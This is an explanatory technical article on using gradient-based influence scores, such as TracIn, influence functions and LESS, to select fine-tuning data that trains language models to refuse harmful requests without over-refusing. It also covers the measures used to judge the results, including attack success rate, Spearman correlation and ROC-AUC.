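# Gradient Features for Selecting Safety Fine-Tuning Data

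## The selection problem and the terms it uses

Gradient features are vectors that describe a training example by how it would change a language model. Researchers use them to choose which examples to train a model on. They are especially appealing in safety work, where developers train models to refuse harmful requests, because it can be hard to tell from an example's text how it will affect the model's behaviour.

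The developer starts with a candidate pool, the full set of examples from which they will select a subset. One such pool, Tulu 3, is a public dataset of 939,343 examples for training chat models. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored all of them for their likely effect on safety. The developer wants to select examples that train a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe but still explain to a chemistry student why ammonium nitrate is unstable. These aims conflict because the easiest way to make a model refuse more harmful requests is to make it refuse more requests of every kind.

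The budget may be a number of training examples or a number of human labels. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the useful scale for training examples at around a million prompts, with quickly diminishing returns after that. Human labels are a much tighter limit. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that each human-labelled example costs about $1.30, against one or two cents for an example that language models write and label themselves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large set of human and machine preferences, gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70 per human label, and between ten seconds and five minutes of a person's time. Banerjee and colleagues divided the crowdworker bill of an older data collection by its number of examples, while the Skywork team costed its own group of fewer than twenty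 trained annotators. At $1.30 each, $1,000 buys 769 labels. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) found in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* that, under tight budgets, choosing informative comparisons to label clearly beat choosing them at random.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, give the problem a formal statement. Let $D$ be the candidate pool, $B$ the budget, and $Q$ a target set, which is a small collection of $M$ examples of the wanted behaviour. The developer looks for the subset $S$ of size $B$ that, after training, gives the lowest average error on the target set:

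$$\hat{S} = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| = B} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta_S; q_j)$$

Here $\theta_S$ is the model after training on $S$, and $\ell$ is its loss, a measure of error that the next paragraphs define. Trying every subset is infeasible because each one would need its own training run, and even a pool of 100 examples contains about 17 trillion subsets of size ten. Practical methods have to estimate the answer from quantities that take less computation.

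### Loss, gradients and the other vectors

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the responses it should give. A typical safety example pairs a request for a phishing email with a short refusal. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Llama 2 7B, for example, has about seven billion of them.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it is

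$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model gives the next token of a refusal a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9, it adds only about 0.11. The sum covers the response but not the prompt, which Lambert describes as standard practice. For safety data, this means that a model trained on a harmful question and a refusal learns to produce the refusal but not to write the question.

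The gradient of an example is the vector of derivatives of its loss, with one entry for each model parameter. An entry of +2 means that a tiny increase in that parameter raises the loss by about twice as much, so a training step moves the parameter down. The gradient for a seven-billion-parameter model has seven billion entries, far too many to store for every example in a pool, so a gradient feature is normally a compressed version of the gradient.

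Some safety data comes as preference pairs, in which one prompt has two responses and a label marks the better one. An annotator might see a request for stalking advice with a refusal and a set of instructions, and mark the refusal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs. Banerjee and colleagues write its loss for a single pair as $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where

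$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The chosen response is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A preference pair therefore has a gradient too, but it depends on which response is labelled as chosen. At the start of training, when the model and its frozen copy still agree, swapping the labels exactly reverses the gradient, so a developer choosing among unlabelled pairs knows each gradient only up to its sign.

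Hidden states and embeddings are alternatives to gradients that take less compute because they don't require a backward pass through the network. A hidden state is the model's own internal activation vector as it processes a text, such as the one it computes at the last word of "How do I kill a Python process?" An embedding is a vector from a separate text-encoding model that represents what a text means, so this question and "How do I stop a running script?" would have similar embeddings.

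Whatever the vectors are, most methods compare them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of (1, 2) and (2, 4) is 1 because they point the same way. It is 0 for perpendicular vectors, such as (1, 2) and (−2, 1), and −1 for opposite vectors. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a long gradient does not count for more than a short one.

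An encoder may place a harmful request with a compliant answer close to the same request with a refusal, because the two texts share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Training on the first pushes the model towards complying and training on the second pushes it towards refusing, a difference that their gradients would ideally show. Reddy and colleagues say they used gradients because they wanted a signal of how an example changes the model, which the surface of the text does not supply. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) are more reserved in their survey, *Interpretation Meets Safety*. They say that similarity between internal vectors finds related data without establishing that the data caused anything, and that gradient comparisons come closer to cause but still estimate poorly what would happen if a developer removed an example.

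### Representation and selection rule

Any method of this kind requires choosing how to turn examples into vectors and how to use those vectors to pick a subset. Papers often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell whether the gradients or the selection rule caused the improvement. Nayak and colleagues separated the two choices by applying the same selection rules to hidden states, embeddings and gradients, with cosine similarity throughout.

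An invented case shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose the target set has two examples: a refusal to help build a weapon and a helpful answer to an innocent question that sounds dangerous. The pool has three candidates, and the budget is two.

| Candidate | Similarity to the weapon refusal | Similarity to the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 |

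One rule, which Nayak and colleagues call doubly greedy, scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any target example and keeps the top scorers. It picks A and B, neither of which resembles the helpful answer. Greedy round-robin cycles through the target examples and picks the most similar remaining candidate for each. It picks A for the weapon refusal and C for the helpful answer. Both rules use the same vectors, but the doubly greedy subset might well produce a model that refuses too much.

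Other rules are based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one set of places to another as efficiently as possible. They spread mass from the target set over nearby candidates and keep the candidates that receive the most. One version gives less mass to candidates in crowded regions so that near-duplicates do not fill the subset. Another can leave some of an unusual target example's mass unassigned.

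Nayak and colleagues held gradient features fixed and trained Llama 2 7B on subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples. Round-robin tended to do best at small budgets and the transport rules at larger ones, while the doubly greedy rule lagged on three of five tasks. These patterns did not hold consistently with a different candidate pool. Random subsets often matched the selected ones, especially as the budget grew, so results reported without a random baseline are weak evidence that a selection method works. The tasks covered reasoning, coding, mathematics and question answering. None tested refusals, so the ranking of rules may not carry over to safety data.

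The same paper argues that all these rules work in roughly the same way, by making the selected subset close to the target set. It proves an upper limit on the trained model's error that shrinks as the subset gets closer. The proof assumes a convex, bounded loss, and a language model's loss is neither. The limit is therefore not guaranteed to hold for language models, but it is a useful guide to what can go wrong. It also includes a term for the gap between the target set and the situations the developer cares about. For example, a target set of weapons refusals may teach little about requests concerning self-harm, however well the rule works. Another term grows when the pool lacks examples of the needed skill, in which case no rule that only matches distributions is reliable.

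### Three uses of gradient features

The most direct use of gradient features is to find training data similar to a target set. LESS, a 2024 method that compresses gradients into short vectors, does this. For this use, a candidate's features must be close to those of the target examples whose loss would fall if the model trained on it. Errors far down the ranking hardly matter, because the developer keeps only the top-ranked candidates.

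A developer may instead want to find data that erodes safety, since fine-tuning on harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's refusals. Developers usually compare candidates with reference examples that pair the same harmful requests with compliant answers and with refusals. This requires finer distinctions, because nearly every candidate is an ordinary question with an ordinary answer, and the features have to detect a slight tendency towards compliance that a reader would not notice. Detectors can also use signals other than gradients. *DataShield* (2026), a filtering method for benign fine-tuning data, divides existing detectors into those based on loss, on gradients and on the model's internal representations.

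Selecting data to cover many different directions needs no target set. The developer compares candidates with one another and looks for a set whose members teach different things, so that a thousand refusals of the same lock-picking question do not use up the budget. This requires features that accurately reflect the distances between all the selected examples. A representation that works well for finding the nearest neighbours of a target could still be a poor measure of how varied a whole set is, so success at one of these uses is weak evidence of success at the others.

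### Measures of success

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives a harmful answer, so a lower ASR means a safer model. The requests may be put plainly or wrapped in a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ASR depends on the judge that marks each answer as a success or a failure, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. ASR also depends on how many attempts count as one attack. If a model has a 1% chance of complying on each independent attempt, ASR is 1% when an attack is a single attempt, but nearly 40% when an attack is fifty attempts and succeeds if any of them does.

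Measured ASR depends on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from a Llama 3 model, ASR was 1.9% under one judge, 7.7% under another, and 5.0% according to a human annotator. Most of the excess in the 7.7% figure came from refusals that the judge counted as successful attacks, mainly in answers to requests about bombs and other weapons. The cutoff for success also affects ASR. When a judge graded answers from 1 to 5, counting grades of 3 and above gave 4.6%, and counting only the top grade gave 1.3%. The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point and not the truth. All eight judges gave a much stronger attack an ASR at least 58 points higher. Large differences in ASR therefore hold across judges, but differences of a few points may not.

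ASR has no chance value, so the natural comparisons are the same model before fine-tuning and the same model after fine-tuning on a random subset of equal size. ASR is also insufficient on its own, because a model that refuses every request scores zero, the best possible result. Reddy and colleagues therefore also report a test of over-refusal, which counts the harmless requests a model refuses, and several tests of general ability.

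Spearman correlation measures whether two rankings agree. It runs from −1, where one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, where they match, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For $n$ items without ties it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Nayak and colleagues sorted a pool into ten bands by distance from the target set, trained a model on 500 examples from each band, and correlated distance with the resulting loss. A useful representation should give a high positive value, because loss ought to rise with distance. Against test accuracy the same representation should give a negative one. Ten points are few, though, and a correlation needs to reach about 0.65 in either direction before it passes the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance.

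ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It equals the probability that a random member of the group being detected scores higher than a random member of the other group. If two unsafe examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the unsafe example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

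A filter can have a high AUC even when most of the examples it removes are harmless, because AUC doesn't account for how rare the unwanted examples are. If 100 of 10,000 examples erode safety, and a cutoff catches 80 of them but also flags a tenth of the rest, then 990 of the 1,070 flagged examples are harmless. Discarding harmless examples at this rate may be acceptable in a pool of a million cheap synthetic examples, but too wasteful when each example has a human label.

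## How a gradient predicts the effect of a training example

Predicting how training on one example changes the loss on another, the target, requires the gradients of both. The training example's gradient determines how the parameters move, and the target's gradient determines how that movement changes the target's loss.

Let $z$ be the training example, $z'$ the target example, and $\theta_t$ the parameters before training step $t$. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a flat slope around the current parameters, gives the target's loss afterwards:

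$$\ell(\theta_{t+1}; z') \approx \ell(\theta_t; z') + \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z') \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

Plain gradient descent on $z$ moves the parameters against the gradient of $z$, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ scales the movement:

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = -\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z)$$

Substituting this step into the expansion gives the reduction in the target's loss:

$$\ell(\theta_t; z') - \ell(\theta_{t+1}; z') \approx \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z')$$

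The influence score for one step is therefore the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. A positive score predicts that training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$, and a negative score predicts an increase.

An invented model has two parameters and a learning rate of 0.01. The target is a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, and its gradient is (2, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Parameter step | Dot product | Predicted change in target loss |
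|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a similar request (aligned) | (4, 2) | (−0.04, −0.02) | 10 | −0.10 |
| Answer to a sum (orthogonal) | (−1, 2) | (0.01, −0.02) | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions for making a poison (opposed) | (−2, −1) | (0.02, 0.01) | −5 | +0.05 |

When the two gradients are orthogonal, changing the first parameter raises the target's loss by 0.02 and changing the second lowers it by 0.02, so the effects cancel.

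### From one step to a training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) extended this estimate to a whole training run with a method called TracIn. In its ideal form, TracIn adds up the actual drops in the target's loss at every step that uses $z$. If each step uses a single example, the scores of all the training examples sum exactly to the total drop in the target's loss over the run.

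Each training step usually averages the gradients of a minibatch, a small group of examples. There is no obvious way to divide the actual drop in loss among those examples, but the first-order estimate of the drop can be divided, because the dot product with an average gradient is the average of the dot products with each example's gradient. In a minibatch of 32, each example's share is one thirty-second of its own dot product.

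Replaying every step of a long run would take too much compute, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. With $k$ checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ and learning rates $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_k$, the score is

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla \ell(\theta_i; z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_i; z')$$

The scores depend on which checkpoints are used. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than those from the last checkpoint. By the end of training, the loss has flattened and the gradients are tiny. In a larger image classifier, scores from an early checkpoint picked out mislabelled deer and frogs, while those from a later one picked out more trucks, probably because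 the model learned the classes at different times.

A developer choosing data needs scores for examples that the model has not trained on. Garima and colleagues point out that the checkpoint formula still makes sense for these examples, because it estimates the effect that $z$ would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observe that using the formula to choose data is circular, because the checkpoints depend on training data that the developer has yet to choose. *LESS*, their method, gets its checkpoints from a short training run on a random sample. It also adjusts the formula for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, and normalises the gradients so that short responses do not dominate.

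### Influence functions and the Hessian

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) instead estimates how the loss on $z'$ would change if $z$ had never been in the training set. Retraining without each example in turn would measure this change, but would require one training run per example. Influence functions, an older technique from statistics, approximate the change with a formula.

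Suppose training has reached the exact minimum $\hat\theta$ of the average loss over $n$ examples. The average gradient there is zero. A little extra weight $\varepsilon$ on $z$ upsets this balance, and the minimum shifts by some amount $\Delta$ until the gradients cancel again:

$$H \Delta + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z) \approx 0$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Solving for the shift gives $\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z)$. Removing $z$ is the same as giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, so the predicted rise in the loss on $z'$ is

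$$\frac{1}{n} \, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z')^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z)$$

Apart from the factor in front, this is the dot product from before with an inverse Hessian in the middle.

Applying the inverse Hessian can change an example's rating from helpful to harmful. If the target gradient is still (2, 1) and a training example has gradient (1, −1), their dot product is 1, so the plain score rates the example as helpful. But if the training loss curves more sharply along the first parameter than the second, with second derivatives of 4 and 1, the inverse Hessian turns (1, −1) into (0.25, −1). The dot product with (2, 1) is then −0.5, so the example is harmful. Changing the first parameter would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data, so the example barely changes it when the model is trained to convergence, and most of the example's effect comes through the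 second parameter.

Koh and Liang found the same kind of error in a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of the same digit as the test image looked helpful and every image of the other digit looked harmful. With the full formula, they found that many images of the same digit were harmful. A comparable error in safety data would be to rate every refusal as helpful to every other refusal.

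But the Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For Llama 2 7B, that is about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, or roughly 98 million terabytes at two bytes each, and the time needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix by approximating the product of its inverse and the target's gradient through a series of smaller calculations, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. They tested the resulting predictions on a small image network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged. When they removed influential examples one at a time and retrained, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

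The formula also assumes that the training loss is convex, so that it has a single minimum, and that training has reached it. Neither assumption holds for a language model, and fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes through the data. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, influence functions on neural networks describe how the trained model responds to extra weight on an example, but do not directly predict the result of retraining without that example.

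TracIn doesn't require a Hessian or a converged model. It estimates how much the steps on $z$ lowered the target's loss during the run, which is closer to what a developer wants to know before a short fine-tuning run. Garima and colleagues also compared TracIn with influence functions on image data in which they had mislabelled 10% of the images. They ranked each image by its influence on its own loss, since a mislabelled image tends to be an outlier that the model learns to fit only by training on that image. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. However, both methods used only the network's last layer, and finding wrong labels is easier than predicting the result of retraining.

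### Large steps and changing gradients

The Taylor expansion is only accurate near the current parameters. Suppose a target's loss is $\theta^2$ and the model is at $\theta = 1$, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is 2. Training on the target itself at a learning rate of 0.1 moves $\theta$ to 0.8. The formula predicts a reduction of 0.40, and the actual reduction is 0.36. At a learning rate of 1, the formula predicts a reduction of 4, which is four times the initial loss, but the step overshoots to $\theta = -1$, where the loss is still 1.

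Learning rates in practice are low enough that the estimate's error over a single step is not the main concern. Garima and colleagues compared the first-order estimate with the actual change in loss at each training step of a digit classifier, for 100 random test images, and found a correlation of 0.978. The correlation would probably differ for a large language model, but the result suggests that the estimate can be good for a single step.

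Errors build up over many training steps because the gradients change. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.5, the derivative of the loss with respect to that word's raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) is −0.5. At 0.9, it is −0.1. A refusal that scores highly at the start of training may therefore change the model little by the end. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which studies the effects of rewriting influential fine-tuning examples, treats influence scores as local to one checkpoint and does not compare scores from different checkpoints. Using more checkpoints helps, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that using only a selection of them may make the estimates less accurate.

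TracIn also does not account for what happens to an effect after the step that caused it. A model may learn to refuse from an example early in the run, then lose that behavior over a thousand steps on examples that comply with every request. TracIn still counts the full drop in loss that the refusal example caused at the time.

### Additivity and redundant subsets

These methods score a subset by adding up the scores of its members. This assumes that an example helps just as much whatever else is in the subset, which can be very wrong when the subset contains duplicates.

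Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability that a model refuses a lock-picking question, with $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the function from the DPO loss. At $\theta = 0$, the probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69 and the gradient is −0.5. With a learning rate of 1, each copy of this refusal in the pool scores 0.25. In training, the first copy lowers the loss by 0.22, the second by 0.13 and the tenth by only 0.01. Ten copies lower it by 0.59 in total, but their scores add up to 2.5, more than three times the initial loss.

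Suppose there is a second target, the refusal of a phishing request, which depends on its own parameter. The pool also holds ten copies of that refusal, each with a slightly lower score of 0.24. A developer who picks the ten highest-scoring examples gets ten lock-picking refusals, which lower the combined loss by 0.59. Five copies of each refusal would have lowered it by about 1.0. Picking by score gives the worse subset because the scores don't reflect what the model has already learned from the examples picked so far.

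Exact duplicates are easy to remove from the pool, but paraphrases of the same question can have nearly the same gradients and cause the same problem. Rescoring the pool after every pick would solve it, but requires computing new gradients for the whole pool each time. A remedy that takes less compute is to add a diversity score, which is higher for subsets whose gradients point in different directions.

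Garima and colleagues present TracIn's treatment of duplicates as an advantage. If a training set contains two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, so a method based on removal could rate both as unimportant even though together they matter a great deal. TracIn assigns influence to both. This is better for finding out where a behaviour came from but worse for selecting data on a limited budget, because both copies may be selected when one would be enough.

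The same problem arises with examples that aren't copies of each other. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) criticises the common practice of scoring examples individually and keeping the highest scorers, because it ignores interactions between examples and has no provable guarantees. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds that removing a large group can change the parameters enough to make a first-order estimate inaccurate. For linear models, including second-order terms brought the estimates closer to the true effects of removing groups.

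How much this worsens the selection in practice depends on the data. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) compared greedy selection with exact solutions on datasets from economics, biology and other fields. The greedy sets often had different members from the exact ones, but their influence was usually close to the best possible. These comparisons used simple statistical models with a single quantity of interest. A pool of fine-tuning data with hundreds of near-identical refusals is a much less favourable case for greedy selection.

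### Tests against actual retraining

The standard test of influence scores is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A researcher removes a random subset of the training data, retrains the model on the rest, and records the loss on a target example. After repeating this many times, the researcher computes the Spearman correlation between the recorded losses and those predicted from the influence scores. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' scores, so the test itself assumes additivity, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for data attribution methods, say that the test requires retraining the model hundreds of times, which rules it out for large models.

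In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) ran the test on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on a mix of three instruction datasets and tried to predict its loss on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When a random 1% of the training data was removed, the established methods TRAK, which works with compressed gradients, and EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian, did no better than guessing. Their own method, MAGIC, reached a correlation of 0.97.

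MAGIC computes the influence exactly by differentiating through the entire training run. For plain gradient descent, its score for $z$ is a sum over the steps that use it:

$$\sum_{t} \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z) \cdot \frac{\partial \ell(\theta_T; z')}{\partial \theta_{t+1}}$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the final model. For the last factor, TracIn uses the gradient of the target's loss at the time of the step, whereas MAGIC uses the gradient of the target's final loss, which accounts for the effect of all later steps on the change. The high correlation therefore suggests that a sum of dot products can predict retraining very well with the right gradients.

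MAGIC is still a linear estimate, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that its accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20% of the training set. They also fixed every source of randomness, such as the order of the data, so the retrained models differed only in their training examples. This makes the test harder for TRAK and EK-FAC, which predict how a training procedure behaves on average over random seeds.

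In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of exact influence on a smaller language model with 92 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and measured how well it predicted the next token after each of 500 other passages. Using 300 retrained models for each removal rate, they found a correlation of 0.995 with 1% of the data removed and 0.996 with 5% removed. The correlations for an image classifier in the same test were lower, at 0.91 and 0.78, so the near-perfect figures may not hold for every model and dataset.

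Calculating exact influence for each target example takes three to five times as much compute as the training run, according to Ilyas and Engstrom. When Chen and colleagues used only 50 such calculations for their 500 targets, the correlation with 1% of the training data removed dropped from 0.995 to 0.39. A developer who only cares about the average loss on a target set could use a single calculation, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. But the training run would still have to include the whole candidate pool, which defeats much of the purpose of selecting data.

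Neither study tested TracIn or LESS, so it is still unknown how well plain gradient dot products predict retraining on language models. TRAK and EK-FAC are more elaborate than a plain dot product and still failed, which is a reason for caution. But LDS may be a stricter test than data selection requires. Random subsets of equal size contain much the same mix of examples, so the differences in loss that a score has to predict are small. A developer only needs the highest-scoring examples to be better than average, which a fairly noisy score could achieve.

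It is also somewhat unclear what high scores measure. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticizes studies of influence on pretraining data for not checking whether the top-scoring examples have the properties that matter for the behaviour, and it cites earlier work in which the scores depended largely on surface features of the text. For data selection, a more direct check is to compare fine-tuning on the selected examples with fine-tuning on a random subset of equal size, which takes two runs instead of hundreds.

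## LESS, a method that selects data by compressed gradients

LESS makes the gradient dot product practical for choosing fine-tuning data. Xia and colleagues used it to select the best 5%, or roughly 13,500 examples, from a pool of about 270,000 drawn from four public instruction datasets. They then compared models fine-tuned on the selected examples with models fine-tuned on random ones. The target set can be tiny, and for one benchmark it had only nine examples.

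LESS first trains the model briefly on random data from the pool. It then computes and compresses a gradient for every candidate, scores the candidates against the target set, and trains a model on the highest-scoring ones.

### Warmup training and the Adam correction

The warmup run fine-tunes the model for four epochs (passes through the data) on a random 5% of the pool and saves a checkpoint after each epoch. It uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ for each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts, and adds their product $BA$ to $W$. An attention matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. At rank 128, which the LESS experiments use, $A$ and $B$ together have about one million entries. Across the whole model, LoRA trains 135 million parameters, just under 2% of the total, and LESS computes gradients only for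 these parameters.

The dot product formula assumes plain gradient descent, but Adam usually works better for fine-tuning language models. When Xia and colleagues trained on the same random quarter of the pool with each optimiser, Adam scored 46.9 on average over three benchmarks and plain gradient descent scored 44.0. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. If $g$ is the gradient of candidate $z$, Adam moves the parameters by $-\eta_t \Gamma(z, \theta_t)$, where

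$$\Gamma(z, \theta_t) = \frac{\beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, g}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2 + \epsilon}}$$

All operations apply entry by entry. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula omits a correction that matters mainly in the earliest steps. Putting this step into the Taylor expansion gives $\eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z') \cdot \Gamma(z, \theta_t)$ as the predicted reduction in the target's loss. This product uses the target's plain gradient because the model never trains on the target.

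The correction can change the sign of a score. Suppose a candidate has gradient (3, 0.3) and the target has gradient (1, −2). Their dot product is 2.4, so plain gradient descent on the candidate would lower the target's loss. But if gradients are usually about 3 for the first parameter and 0.3 for the second, Adam divides by these typical sizes and moves both parameters equally. Ignoring momentum, $\Gamma$ is then (1, 1). Its dot product with the target's gradient is −1, so training on the candidate would raise the target's loss.

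Adam's running averages come from earlier training steps, so a model that has not started fine-tuning has none. LESS also needs checkpoints from training on the data it has yet to choose. The warmup run supplies approximations of both. At a given checkpoint, every candidate shares the same averages, $m_t$ and $v_t$, so candidates differ only in their gradients.

Without a warmup, data that LESS selected using the base Llama 2 7B gave an average score of 46.2 over the three benchmarks, barely above the 46.0 for random data. A warmup on 5% of the pool raised the average to 49.3, on 25% to 49.9, and on the whole pool to 50.5. Gradients from Llama 2 7B Chat, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, also gave only 46.2, so instruction training on other data did not replace a warmup on this pool.

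This comparison changes both the warmup and the gradient formula, because the models without a warmup had no Adam averages and Xia and colleagues had to score the pool with plain gradients. In a separate test after a warmup on the whole pool, plain gradients scored 49.7 and Adam-adjusted ones 50.5, though plain gradients were slightly ahead on one of the three benchmarks. Using only the sign of each gradient entry, which approximates Adam early in training, scored 47.8. The lack of Adam adjustment therefore probably explains little of the gap, and the warmup seems to matter much more than the optimiser formula.

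Scoring data with all four checkpoints instead of one also raised average performance from 47.8 to 49.3. Xia and colleagues think this is because gradients change a lot at the start of instruction tuning.

### Random projection

Even with LoRA, each candidate has a vector of 135 million numbers at every checkpoint. LESS shortens each vector to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix whose entries are equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each of the 8,192 numbers is therefore the sum of all the original entries after random sign changes. LESS uses the same matrix for candidates and target examples, so their compressed vectors remain comparable.

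A small example shows why this compression preserves dot products on average. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3) have a dot product of 5. With the signs (+, +), they compress to 3 and 4, whose product is 12. With the signs (+, −), they compress to 1 and −2, whose product is −2. The other two sign patterns also give 12 and −2, so the average over all four is 5. This works because products of entries in different positions are positive as often as negative and cancel out, leaving only the products of matching entries, which the signs don't change.

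A projection to $d$ numbers averages $d$ such estimates. For vectors of length 1 that are nearly perpendicular, the typical error in the dot product is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.011 for 8,192 dimensions and 0.031 for 1,024. This error does not depend on the number of entries in the original vectors, so the method can compress a gradient more than 16,000 times.

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to a whole collection of vectors. For any $n$ vectors and any tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, a suitable random projection to a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n / \varepsilon^2$ will, with high probability, preserve the squared distance between every pair to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. Dot products follow from distances, because

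$$u \cdot v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - \lVert u - v \rVert^2\right)$$

The logarithm means that going from a thousand examples to a million only doubles the required dimensions, while halving the tolerance quadruples them.

The lemma does not guarantee that the ranking of candidates stays the same. With a typical error of 0.011, two candidates whose true cosines are 0.200 and 0.205 can easily swap places. Among 270,000 candidates, the largest error would be around 0.05. Swaps near the cutoff hardly matter when the developer is keeping thousands of examples. The lemma also has no bearing on whether the full gradient was a good predictor.

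Xia and colleagues tried four projection sizes, with one training run for each. The average score rose from 48.4 with 1,024 dimensions to 48.8, 49.2 and 49.7 with 8,192. Even the smallest size scored well above random selection. Most of the improvement came from two benchmarks, and the score on the third barely changed.

LESS stores the compressed vectors in a table with an entry for each candidate at each checkpoint. Computing this table takes most of the method's running time, but the table doesn't depend on the target set. A developer who has selected data for refusing weapons requests can reuse it to select data about self-harm, and only needs to compute gradients for the new target examples.

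### Scores and the length of responses

Many target sets divide naturally into subtasks, such as the subjects of an exam. LESS averages the compressed gradients of the target examples in each subtask $j$ at each checkpoint $i$ to get a mean gradient $\bar g_{ij}$. A candidate's score is

$$\mathrm{score}(z) = \max_j \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\!\left(\bar g_{ij},\, \tilde\Gamma(z, \theta_i)\right)$$

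where $\tilde\Gamma$ is the compressed Adam step and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$. This is the doubly greedy rule, applied to subtasks instead of single target examples, so a candidate that helps with one subtask can score highly even if it is useless for the rest.

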